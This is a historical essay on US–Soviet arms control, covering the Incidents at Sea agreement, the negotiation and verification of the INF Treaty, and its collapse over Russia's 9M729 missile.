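The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which finished off SALT II, also put the yearly review at risk. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that when the American landing ship *Harlan County* went to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea in April 1980, Washington complained to the Soviet naval attaché of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer argued against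 it, because the Soviets might then claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and because the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went, but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were hurt, and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage, and Washington protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the protest as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet officers open about what their ships had done and anxious to save the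 agreement. This episode is the strongest case for the agreement, although the evidence comes mostly from American officers who took part in the process and thought well of it.

The agreement was less useful when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union regarded as its own, to assert a legal right of passage. Soviet warships rammed both, and a photograph described by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) shows a frigate running along the side of the cruiser *Yorktown* to force it away. The 1972 rules applied to the high seas, and the two governments had to settle this dispute with a separate statement on the law of passage. Rules of conduct can prevent accidents and discourage bravado, but they cannot settle a dispute over who is allowed in an area. Such disputes were also a large part of the trouble with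 later American arrangements with China.

### The agreement with Russia today

Russia took over the agreement from the Soviet Union. It renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, and neither government appears to have done so.

Compliance has been uneven. In April 2016 a Russian attack plane passed within an estimated 30 feet of the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). The two navies reaffirmed the agreement at a review that June. They met again in July 2017, but that November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea.

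The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a review on 25 May 2021, after the pandemic prevented one in 2020. It is unclear whether the reviews have continued since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Winkler wrote in May 2022 that the war could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but that the 1972 negotiators had designed theirs for such a time, when either side might mistake a captain's error for an act of war.

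## The INF Treaty: how Reagan and Gorbachev came to sign

The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy weapons they already had, which the 1972 agreements had not. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. At the signing in Washington on 8 December 1987, Reagan said that unlike earlier treaties it "didn't simply codify the status quo", as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. He had proposed the treaty's central idea in 1981, when hardly anyone expected Moscow to accept it.

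### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with one that NATO called the SS-20. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explains why the new missile alarmed Europeans. The old missiles carried one warhead each, took a long time to prepare and were hard to move. The SS-20 carried three warheads, which were more accurate, and its crew could drive it around and hide it until launch. With a range of 5,000 kilometres, it could hit most western European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. That range also fell just short of 5,500 kilometres, where SALT II's definition of a long-range missile began.

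Soviet leaders seem to have given little thought to how Europe would react. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet defence-industry official. He said the defence minister and the party secretaries for defence and the arms industry made the decision by themselves, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

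Washington was not very worried either, because its long-range forces already countered the SS-20. But the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was worried, and in late 1977 he warned that the Soviet advantage in Europe was growing just as SALT II was about to lock in equality in long-range weapons. In December 1979 NATO decided to prepare 572 new American missiles for deployment in five European countries, and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. The plan included 464 cruise missiles, which fly slowly, and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which would replace older Pershings in West Germany and could reach Soviet territory very quickly. The United States put the Pershing II's range at 1,800 kilometres, just short of Moscow, while Soviet officials put it at about 2,400, enough to reach the city.

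### The zero option

Reagan inherited both halves of this plan in January 1981. Time reported that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, was the most influential official in deciding what to offer Moscow. Perle had fought SALT as a Senate aide to Henry Jackson. He championed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped every SS-20 and the older missiles of the same class. According to Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, the Pentagon had borrowed the idea from Europeans.

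Many people concluded that the Pentagon wanted the talks to fail. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, objected that zero was "not negotiable" and might look like "a frivolous propaganda exercise". History News Network, which quotes him, adds that Perle did not see this as a drawback because he was not eager for an agreement. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a speaker recalls that people saw the proposal as an attempt to sabotage the negotiations.

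A secret paper from October 1981 is better evidence of what the offer's supporters expected. Reagan's national security adviser circulated it to senior officials (Allen, 1981, *National Security Planning Group Meeting*). According to the paper, a long stalemate would do most to help NATO deploy its missiles, provided that Moscow caused the stalemate by refusing an offer that Europeans admired. "We would be entitled to don our white hats," it said, and the offer might even make Reagan a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize.

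But the author also explained how the proposal could succeed. Moscow would never trade real missiles for "paper airplanes", but it might dismantle them if it feared that NATO would deploy its own. A total ban would be easier to check than a ceiling, because nobody would have to count spare missiles. The author called zero "the right position to take", morally and militarily. The author most feared a Soviet offer to cut the SS-20 force from 250 to 150 if NATO deployed nothing, because the allies might accept it.

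The Pentagon's hawks probably expected Moscow to refuse, but they had chosen a proposal that suited them either way. A refusal would give NATO a better case for deploying its missiles, and acceptance would eliminate the SS-20s.

Reagan seems to have meant the offer more literally. At a National Security Council meeting on 12 November, Haig suggested asking for "the lowest possible number" of missiles instead, though he agreed that zero was the ultimate goal. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, answered, "Then we should say so," and Reagan sided with him. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981) made zero the official position four days later, and Reagan announced it on 18 November.

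### A walk in the woods and a walkout

The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981, with Paul Nitze leading the American delegation. The Soviets proposed that each side keep 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, falling to 300 by 1990. Because the proposal counted British and French weapons toward the American total, these seemingly equal limits left no room for the new American missiles.

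Nitze had almost no authority to compromise, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. In the summer of 1982 he went for a walk in the woods outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and proposed a deal anyway. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. An American launcher carried four cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have had 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225. In return, the United States would have given up the Pershing II. The Soviet Union could have kept 90 SS-20s in Asia.

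Weinberger's office objected that the deal banned American ballistic missiles from Europe but allowed Soviet ones. Moscow did not support it either, which Bohlen and colleagues consider the more important obstacle. They report that most analysts thought Soviet leaders had little interest in a deal at this stage because they hoped the huge protests in western Europe would stop the deployment for them.

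In 1983 the Americans offered equal limits above zero, first 450 warheads each and later 420. Some officials wanted to offer more to keep the Soviets negotiating. Reagan wrote in his diary that October, "We can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet." The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

### What Gorbachev conceded

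By the end of 1984 Moscow was quietly signalling that it wanted to resume negotiations, and in January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to new talks. Gorbachev took power only that March, so he was not responsible for the Soviet decision to return, but he made nearly all the important Soviet concessions.

| Date | Soviet concession |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | No compensation for British and French nuclear weapons |
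| October 1986 | No Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe |
| February 1987 | A separate treaty, whatever happened to missile defences and long-range weapons |
| April 1987 | Shorter-range missiles included, among them the new Oka |
| July 1987 | No intermediate-range missiles in Asia |

In January 1986 Gorbachev had also proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. Savranskaya and Blanton cite Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, who said that its drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it and valued it mainly as propaganda. If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would still have the larger conventional forces. Pentagon officials had reasoned much the same way about the zero option.

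Both leaders then took seriously proposals that their officials had written partly for show. Reagan wrote of the plan to abolish nuclear weapons that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." According to Grachev, Gorbachev used the plan to trap his own generals, who could hardly oppose deep cuts after proposing to abolish all nuclear weapons.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in Iceland in October 1986 and discussed enormous cuts in long-range weapons, and even the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was also willing to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping a small force elsewhere. But he would agree only if Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. Gorbachev feared it would help the United States strike first. Reagan refused, and they left without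 an agreement. Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had hoped SDI would be a bargaining chip, as Safeguard had been for Nixon, and was shocked to learn that Reagan would not trade it for anything.

### Separating the treaty from missile defence

In early February 1987 Kissinger and other former American officials visited Moscow and told Akhromeyev that the talks would not progress as long as he insisted on one package. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises a memorandum that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote after the visit, on 25 February. Yakovlev based his argument mainly on American politics. The right was strong in the Republican Party, and Reagan had less than two years left in office. The Iran-Contra scandal had also badly weakened Reagan. It broke in November 1986, when Americans learned that his officials had secretly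 sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed a quick success on something smaller before he could get a treaty on long-range weapons from Reagan. A bold offer would also distract Europeans from the Soviet nuclear test planned for the next day.

The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, agreed on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later. It helped that he had become less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists had told him it would not work.

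In April the American secretary of state, George Shultz, came to Moscow and asked that the treaty cover the Oka, a new mobile missile known in the West as the SS-23. The Soviet Union had tested it to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Shultz said that if the treaty left out the Oka, the United States would have to deploy a similar missile in Europe. Gorbachev gave way, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

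Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, knew that their generals would object, so they left Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting and invited him in afterwards. The defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through the Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov with someone more loyal. Even so, the military leadership accepted the Oka's inclusion only after six months of pressure.

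Soviet files from that October show that one version of the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres and that officials advised against telling the Americans. So the American negotiators had been right to doubt the official figure.

The last obstacle was 72 older Pershing missiles that belonged to West Germany. Washington would not negotiate about an ally's weapons, but after a private appeal from Reagan, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to scrap them once the American and Soviet missiles were gone. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December.

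### Why Moscow accepted unequal cuts

| Missiles destroyed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 677 | 889 |
| Shorter-range | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it was more worried about the American ones. In a meeting before one of the summits, Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet commanders supported the treaty for the same reason, despite their anger about the Oka. This is good evidence that Western leverage produced the treaty. Before NATO deployed its missiles, Moscow had nothing to gain by giving up the SS-20, since protesters might have stopped the deployment without any Soviet concession.

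Leverage explains the treaty's timing less well. The American missiles began arriving in Europe in 1983, and the Soviets first responded by leaving the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" because it had made Moscow harden its position. 1984 provides a brief test of leverage without Gorbachev, since the missiles were in Europe and he was not yet in charge. Moscow moved back towards negotiations that year but did not offer to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles.

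The Oka missile is harder for the leverage view to explain. The 1981 paper confidently predicted that Moscow would not give up existing missiles in exchange for ones the United States had not built. But in 1987 the United States had no missiles like the Oka, and Gorbachev gave up 239 Okas partly to stop Washington from building similar ones.

Gorbachev's own aims explain this better. He thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy and saw the treaty as a first step towards ending that race. In January 1986 his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev recognised there was no real risk in disarming, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". But saving money does not explain why he signed this particular treaty, which left the much larger long-range forces alone. He wanted to sign a treaty with Reagan in 1988 to halve those forces, but it was Reagan's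 successor who signed START I.

Soviet military thinking had also changed before Gorbachev took power. War plans assumed that Soviet and allied troops would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. Studies by the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that the troops could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Some Soviet planners therefore had a hawkish reason to want nuclear weapons out of Europe, since their larger armies would then be a greater advantage. Kissinger opposed the treaty for the same reason.

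The United States had offered the zero option since 1981, so the offer alone cannot explain why the two sides reached a treaty in 1987. In between, American missiles were deployed in Europe and the Soviet leadership changed, and it is impossible to tell from one case whether either would have been enough without the other. The deployment gave any Soviet leader a reason to trade, but accepting American terms required one who was willing to overrule his own marshals.

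### In what sense Reagan was a hawk

Reagan oversaw the largest peacetime military build-up in American history, attacked SALT II and believed that the Soviet Union cheated on its agreements. But he also loathed nuclear weapons, and Kenneth Adelman, who ran his arms control agency, called him an "anti-nuclear hawk". Adelman remembered that conservatives had made fun of Jimmy Carter for wanting to eliminate nuclear weapons, and then found that Reagan's ideas went further than Carter's.

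Granieri argues that Reagan objected to earlier treaties because they let the Soviet Union cheat and because they limited the growth of arsenals instead of cutting them. Reagan thought the United States had to build up its forces until Moscow would agree to real reductions. A hawk who only wanted military advantage would have had less reason to accept Gorbachev's offer to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, since the United States would have to give up the Pershing II after years of political effort to deploy it in Europe.

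Some historians have given more weight to a war scare. In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer, which Soviet leaders thought might be preparation for a real attack. In Granieri's summary, the historian Beth Fischer argued that the scare and the approaching election led Reagan to reverse his policy. Granieri sees much more continuity in that policy, and Fischer has since revised her view. The scare may well have made Reagan keener to talk, but he had already written to Brezhnev in the spring of 1981 asking for a "meaningful and constructive dialogue", and that autumn he proposed the zero option, the central bargain of the treaty he signed in 1987.

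Iran-Contra gave Reagan another motive. In December 1986 he noted unhappily in his diary that 60 per cent of Americans did not think he was telling the truth. The historian Sean Wilentz, whom Granieri quotes, calls the work with Gorbachev "an escape route out of his political morass". Reagan clearly needed a success, but he had wanted this agreement for six years. The scandal probably mattered more in Moscow, where Yakovlev used it to argue for moving quickly.

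Reagan also wanted fewer nuclear weapons as an end in itself, much as a dove would, so his signature was weaker evidence of Soviet good faith than a more typical hawk's would have been. Voters who knew him only as a Cold Warrior may have found it more reassuring than they should have.

### How American officials came to believe Moscow

Governments often make friendly gestures that mean little, so the other side has to decide which ones to believe. The usual theory is that a gesture is credible if the sender gives something up. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, tested this on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, from an arms control offer in 1955 to the troop cuts that Gorbachev announced in 1988. Bowen found that American officials tended to believe Soviet leaders who put their own political position at risk, for example by acting against the interests of the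 army. A sacrifice by the country was not enough.

Gorbachev's conduct fits the pattern in Bowen's nine cases, although the INF Treaty is not one of them. He overruled his generals on the Oka and then replaced his defence minister, but Americans could see only part of this. Press reports the next day gave the impression that Akhromeyev had been present for the whole discussion with Shultz, so to outsiders the concession appeared to have the army's approval.

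In March 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of inspections at any time and place, which surprised the Americans. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador, thought this became a symbol of growing trust. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, goes further and argues that the missiles would never have left Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other.

Much of Reagan's government did not share that trust. On 24 November 1987, two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, wrote that Gorbachev's reforms were only a "breathing space" before a further rise in Soviet military power. He predicted that Gorbachev would accept only cuts that protected existing Soviet advantages, although Gorbachev had already agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Within about a year, Gorbachev also announced a withdrawal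 from Afghanistan and large cuts in conventional forces. The two leaders trusted each other enough to sign the treaty, even though the Soviet concession on missiles had not persuaded Gates.

### The revolt on the right

Kissinger lobbied Reagan against the zero option in the spring of 1987. He doubted that inspections would work, and feared that without nuclear missiles central Europe would be vulnerable to the larger Soviet armies. On 22 May William F. Buckley's *National Review* ran an article by Kissinger and Nixon, with the words "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on the cover. Buckley sent Reagan an advance copy and assured him of his friendship. He also pointed out that the critics included Haig and Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, as well as what he called the "knee-jerk Right".

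One conservative activist called Reagan "a useful idiot for Kremlin propaganda", and the *Washington Times* compared him to Neville Chamberlain at Munich.

Weinberger was the most important hawk to stay loyal. In September 1987 he argued for keeping some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and Reagan overruled him. When he resigned in November, newspapers suggested that he opposed the treaty. He found this ironic, "because I had proposed the treaty in the first place". He called the treaty "very good" but remained sceptical of Gorbachev, and that scepticism made his endorsement more valuable.

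Reagan also protected the programmes that conservatives cared about most. He instructed in writing that the summit "must in no way complicate" a strong defence budget or SDI. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, told Akhromeyev that Congress would never approve a treaty on long-range weapons if people thought it undermined SDI.

On 10 December, Vice President George H. W. Bush rode to the airport with Gorbachev, accompanied only by a Soviet interpreter. Bush warned him to expect some unpleasant things in the coming election campaign, and said that a Republican like himself would be better able than a Democrat to get agreements with Moscow approved.

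The public already supported Reagan. In a *Washington Post* poll published on 15 December, his approval rating was 58 per cent, up from 50, and 65 per cent of Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably. The negotiators had also prepared the Senate. One participant recalls in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2012) that they kept a core group of interested senators informed throughout because they knew how earlier treaties had failed there.

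Some senators still had doubts about the security of Europe and the United States, which delayed the vote. Opponents proposed amendments that would have postponed the treaty or tied it to other Soviet behaviour. The Senate rejected them because changing the text would have meant negotiating with Moscow again. On 27 May 1988 it approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The five who voted no were the Republicans Jesse Helms, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and Malcolm Wallop, and the Democrat Ernest Hollings. Opponents mainly objected that Moscow could not be trusted to comply, that its conventional forces were too strong, and that the treaty destroyed missiles but let both countries keep the warheads.

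Senators who supported the treaty also wanted protection against their own president, so they attached a condition that no administration could later give the treaty a different meaning from the one the Senate had been told. Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty in this way in 1985 to make room for SDI tests.

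## The INF Treaty: how compliance was checked, and how it ended

The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, five days after the Senate approved it. The Pentagon had set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to send inspectors to Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. The account below relies mainly on the agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993).

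### From the first lists to the last missile

Checking began with a data exchange in which each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment and the sites where it kept them. The two governments updated these lists twice a year. The Soviet Union listed 130 sites, while the United States listed only 31 because it kept its missiles at a few large bases.

In the summer of 1988 inspectors spent 60 days comparing the lists with what they found. American teams visited 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia during these baseline inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The only Soviet site they left out was Votkinsk, where inspectors were about to move in permanently.

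Each side then had to destroy its missiles and launchers with the other's inspectors there to record it. The treaty allowed 18 months for shorter-range missiles and three years for intermediate-range ones. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the Americans who watched the first Soviet missile destroyed, at the Kapustin Yar test range in August 1988. The Soviet Union finished on 28 May 1991, four days before the deadline. According to International Information Programs, a US government service, the Soviet missiles destroyed included 654 SS-20s, and the American ones included 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles. The two countries also destroyed 1,114 launchers.

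Once a government had emptied a site, inspectors came to confirm that nothing was left. After that they could return at short notice. A team of ten flew to an agreed entry point, such as Moscow, and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection lasted 24 hours. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Inspectors could still visit a site after it had been put to a new use. The Soviet Union reused some of its old bases for a long-range missile, the SS-25, so Americans could keep visiting bases that were part of its current nuclear force.

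| Inspections | By the United States | By the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1988 | 114 | 31 |
| Closing of sites, 1988–91 | 133 | 31 |
| Short-notice, 1988–2001 | up to 185 | up to 185 |
| Permanent monitoring | up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk | up to 30 inspectors at Magna |

The Special Verification Commission, which first met in Geneva on 6 June 1988, dealt with disputes and worked out detailed procedures.

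### The gate at Votkinsk

A factory in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had almost identical first stages and left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railway cars. An inspector at the gate therefore could not tell by looking whether a canister held a permitted missile or a banned one.

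The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer (3.07 metres, compared with 2.87). Inspectors had to detect that difference inside a closed canister. They first measured any railway car big enough to hold a banned missile, and could then X-ray it with CargoScan, a system that showed the dimensions of the second stage. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened.

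Those eight openings would not have been enough by themselves. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and eight were secretly SS-20s. Opening eight canisters at random would expose the cheating about 59 per cent of the time. If only one of the 80 were an SS-20, the chance would be 10 per cent. The X-ray solved this problem because the inspectors could use it on every missile.

The Americans could not use CargoScan at once. On 1 March 1990 their commander asked to scan a railway car, and the Soviet officials refused because the two sides had not yet agreed that the system was ready. The Americans watched the car in a building for eight days before the Soviets moved it out, and two more cars left without a scan. The commander had the first canister opened, as the treaty allowed, and James Baker, the secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries spent five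 days at the plant and changed some procedures. FAS records that CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

The Soviets had a matching post at Magna in Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States was building nothing there that resembled a banned missile, so the Soviet inspectors only had to stop, weigh and measure large vehicles.

Neither side's inspectors could enter the plant they were watching. An American nurse at Votkinsk wrote that the 30 inspectors lived on a site of about two and a half acres, had to ask a day ahead to leave it, and always had an escort outside it.

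### Why a ban was easier to check than a limit

If a treaty allows 100 missiles, an inspector who sees ten learns very little unless he also knows where the other 90 are. Under a ban, a single missile proves a violation. A ban also ends the training, test flights and production of spare parts that could hide extra missiles. For most of 1987 the two governments planned to let each side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles outside Europe, so these activities would have continued. Gorbachev's decision in July to give up the Soviet missiles in Asia made the treaty much easier to verify.

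In a 1989 finding in the *National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress estimated that about 120 Soviet sites might need inspection under the INF Treaty, compared with about 2,500 under START, which would limit long-range weapons without banning them. Part of the gap arose because the long-range forces were much larger.

Coe and Vaynman, however, point out that a ban needs closer monitoring than a generous limit, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. This was not much of a worry in 1987, because both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads and a few hidden SS-20s would have added little to what Moscow could already do.

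### Asking for everything, then retreating

From the first round of talks in the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded inspections at any time and almost any place. Some officials probably made the demand because they expected Moscow to refuse it. A participant recalls in The Foreign Service Journal that a substantial part of the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections that were "deliberately unrealistic".

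In 1987 Moscow stopped refusing strict compliance checks. The National Security Archive's documents show that in April Gorbachev offered Shultz stricter checks than the Americans were ready for. Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, pointed out that Washington wanted inspectors only at factory gates, while Moscow would let them inside the factories.

Officials in Washington then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman's appendix describes the officials' worries about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. Some called the American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. By late summer Time magazine was writing of Reagan's "retreat on verification", which worried his right-wing supporters. In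 November, with the missile cuts already settled, the two governments were still arguing over which American sites Soviet inspectors could visit.

Soviet leaders had a similar argument a year earlier, at a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on inspecting conventional forces. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that the Americans would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Shevardnadze later wrote that Soviet secrecy had mostly served to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

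American hawks had long said they could not trust a treaty without strict inspections. When strict inspections became possible, many decided they preferred weaker ones. Some had never been sincere, but others had not considered that their own side would be inspected too.

### When enough checking is too much

Coe and Vaynman built their theory of arms control around this problem. In their model, inspections must be likely enough to expose cheating (the transparency requirement). They must also not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned (the security requirement).

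In simplified notation, the security requirement is

A(τ) + R ≤ T

T is the total value that the two countries share under the deal. R is what the inspected country could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. A is what the inspecting country could get by starting a war or an arms race with the other. A rises with τ, the chance of detecting secret arming, because inspectors who are more likely to find weapons also learn more about everything else. If A and R together exceed T, no division of the deal's value can satisfy both sides.

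The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose T is 10 and R is 4, so A can be at most 6. Satellites alone would detect cheating 20 per cent of the time, but deterring it would require a detection rate of at least 60 per cent.

| Chance of detection | A if inspections reveal few other secrets | A if they reveal many |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (satellites only) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 8.0 |

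When inspections reveal few other secrets, any level of detection from 60 to 70 per cent will support a deal. When they reveal many, A passes 6 well before detection reaches 60 per cent, and no inspection system will work. Coe and Vaynman conclude that arms control is rare because the second situation is common. More surprisingly, they also find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

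Negotiators can therefore make a treaty possible by designing inspections that reveal less. CargoScan showed the length of a missile's second stage but not how the SS-25 worked, and the Soviets cared enough about this limit to complain later that its images were several centimetres too large. Negotiators also restricted what inspectors could learn by allowing permanent monitoring at only one factory on each side and keeping the inspectors outside it.

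Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's example of a case with no such solution. In the 1990s UN inspectors were looking for weapons of mass destruction there while the United States was secretly trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have shown how his guards protected him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the visits, and the United States concluded that he was hiding weapons. He had suspended his programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think better inspections that did not endanger Saddam would have prevented the war, but this is hard to know because the United States also wanted him removed from power.

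Their account of the INF Treaty fits the American side well, because officials retreated as soon as they took the risk to their own secrets seriously. It fits the Soviet side less well, because Soviet factories held much the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983. The main change was that Gorbachev wanted a treaty and was willing to overrule his generals, which may be why the risks started to look small. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that one has to ask why rivals would negotiate at all before working out how to verify an agreement.

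### The 9M729

Inspections continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, and Russia and other successor states took over its obligations. The last short-notice inspections took place in 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ended, though the treaty itself had no end date.

Russia probably began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to a US government report described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. Flight tests began in the late 2000s. A 2018 statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence explains how Russia disguised them. The treaty let a country test a missile of banned range from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same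 missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range.

Obama's officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia of a violation in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), they gave the Russians the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. But Washington did not publicly name the missile until November 2017. Publishing such evidence can reveal how a government got it, so a country that detects a violation may find it hard to prove it to others.

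Russia denied the charge. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the 9M729 was a modified version of a legal missile and that Russia had never tested it to a banned range. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), an independent research site, replied that this was no defence, because the treaty banned any ground-launched missile capable of that range, even if no one had tested it that far. But the site distrusted the Pentagon's statement that Russia had tested the missile well beyond the limit. In January 2019 Russian officials showed the missile to foreign visitors. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces noted in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) that the officials' briefing did not deal with the two kinds of test.

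Moscow also accused the United States of violations. It said that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, that the target missiles the United States used in missile defence tests had banned ranges, and that armed drones were cruise missiles under the treaty's definition. Washington rejected all three charges. Inspecting the launchers might have helped resolve the first charge, but the treaty gave neither side a right to visit new sites. The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling any of the disputes.

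### The American withdrawal

On 20 October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. In December his administration gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia had to get rid of the missile or its launcher, or shorten the missile's range in a way that Washington could verify (The Moscow Times, *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty*, 2018). Russia did none of these. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

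The other reason for the withdrawal was China, which had never been a party to the treaty and had built a large force of ground-launched missiles with ranges that the treaty denied to the United States. Trump mentioned both China and Russia when he announced the decision. According to an AFP report on SpaceWar, any rescue of the treaty would probably have to include China, which had no reason to give up much of its missile force to settle a quarrel between two other countries. The United States might therefore have left even if Russia had backed down.

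### Detection without an answer

The treaty lasted 31 years, but Russia appears to have been breaking it for about the last ten. Tests of the new missile, the 9M729, began some years after the inspectors went home. More years of the same inspections would probably not have caught it. Though the inspectors had been very good at confirming that old missiles were gone, the treaty gave them little chance of finding new ones. The short-notice visits covered sites on the original lists, and the permanent post at Votkinsk watched a factory for ballistic missiles. The 9M729 was a cruise missile from a different factory, so it fell outside both.

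The exception for fixed launchers was a more serious weakness. The treaty banned these missiles on land but allowed them at sea and in the air, and according to CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*, the 9M729 is probably related to a Russian naval missile. The negotiators knew that a permitted missile built at Votkinsk looked like a banned one, and they wrote special rules for it, but they had no comparable check on cruise missile tests.

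American intelligence detected the violation anyway. The United States accused Russia before the missile's tests ended in 2015 and several years before Russia had fielded multiple battalions of it. The monitoring therefore met the usual American standard, which is to detect a significant violation in time to respond.

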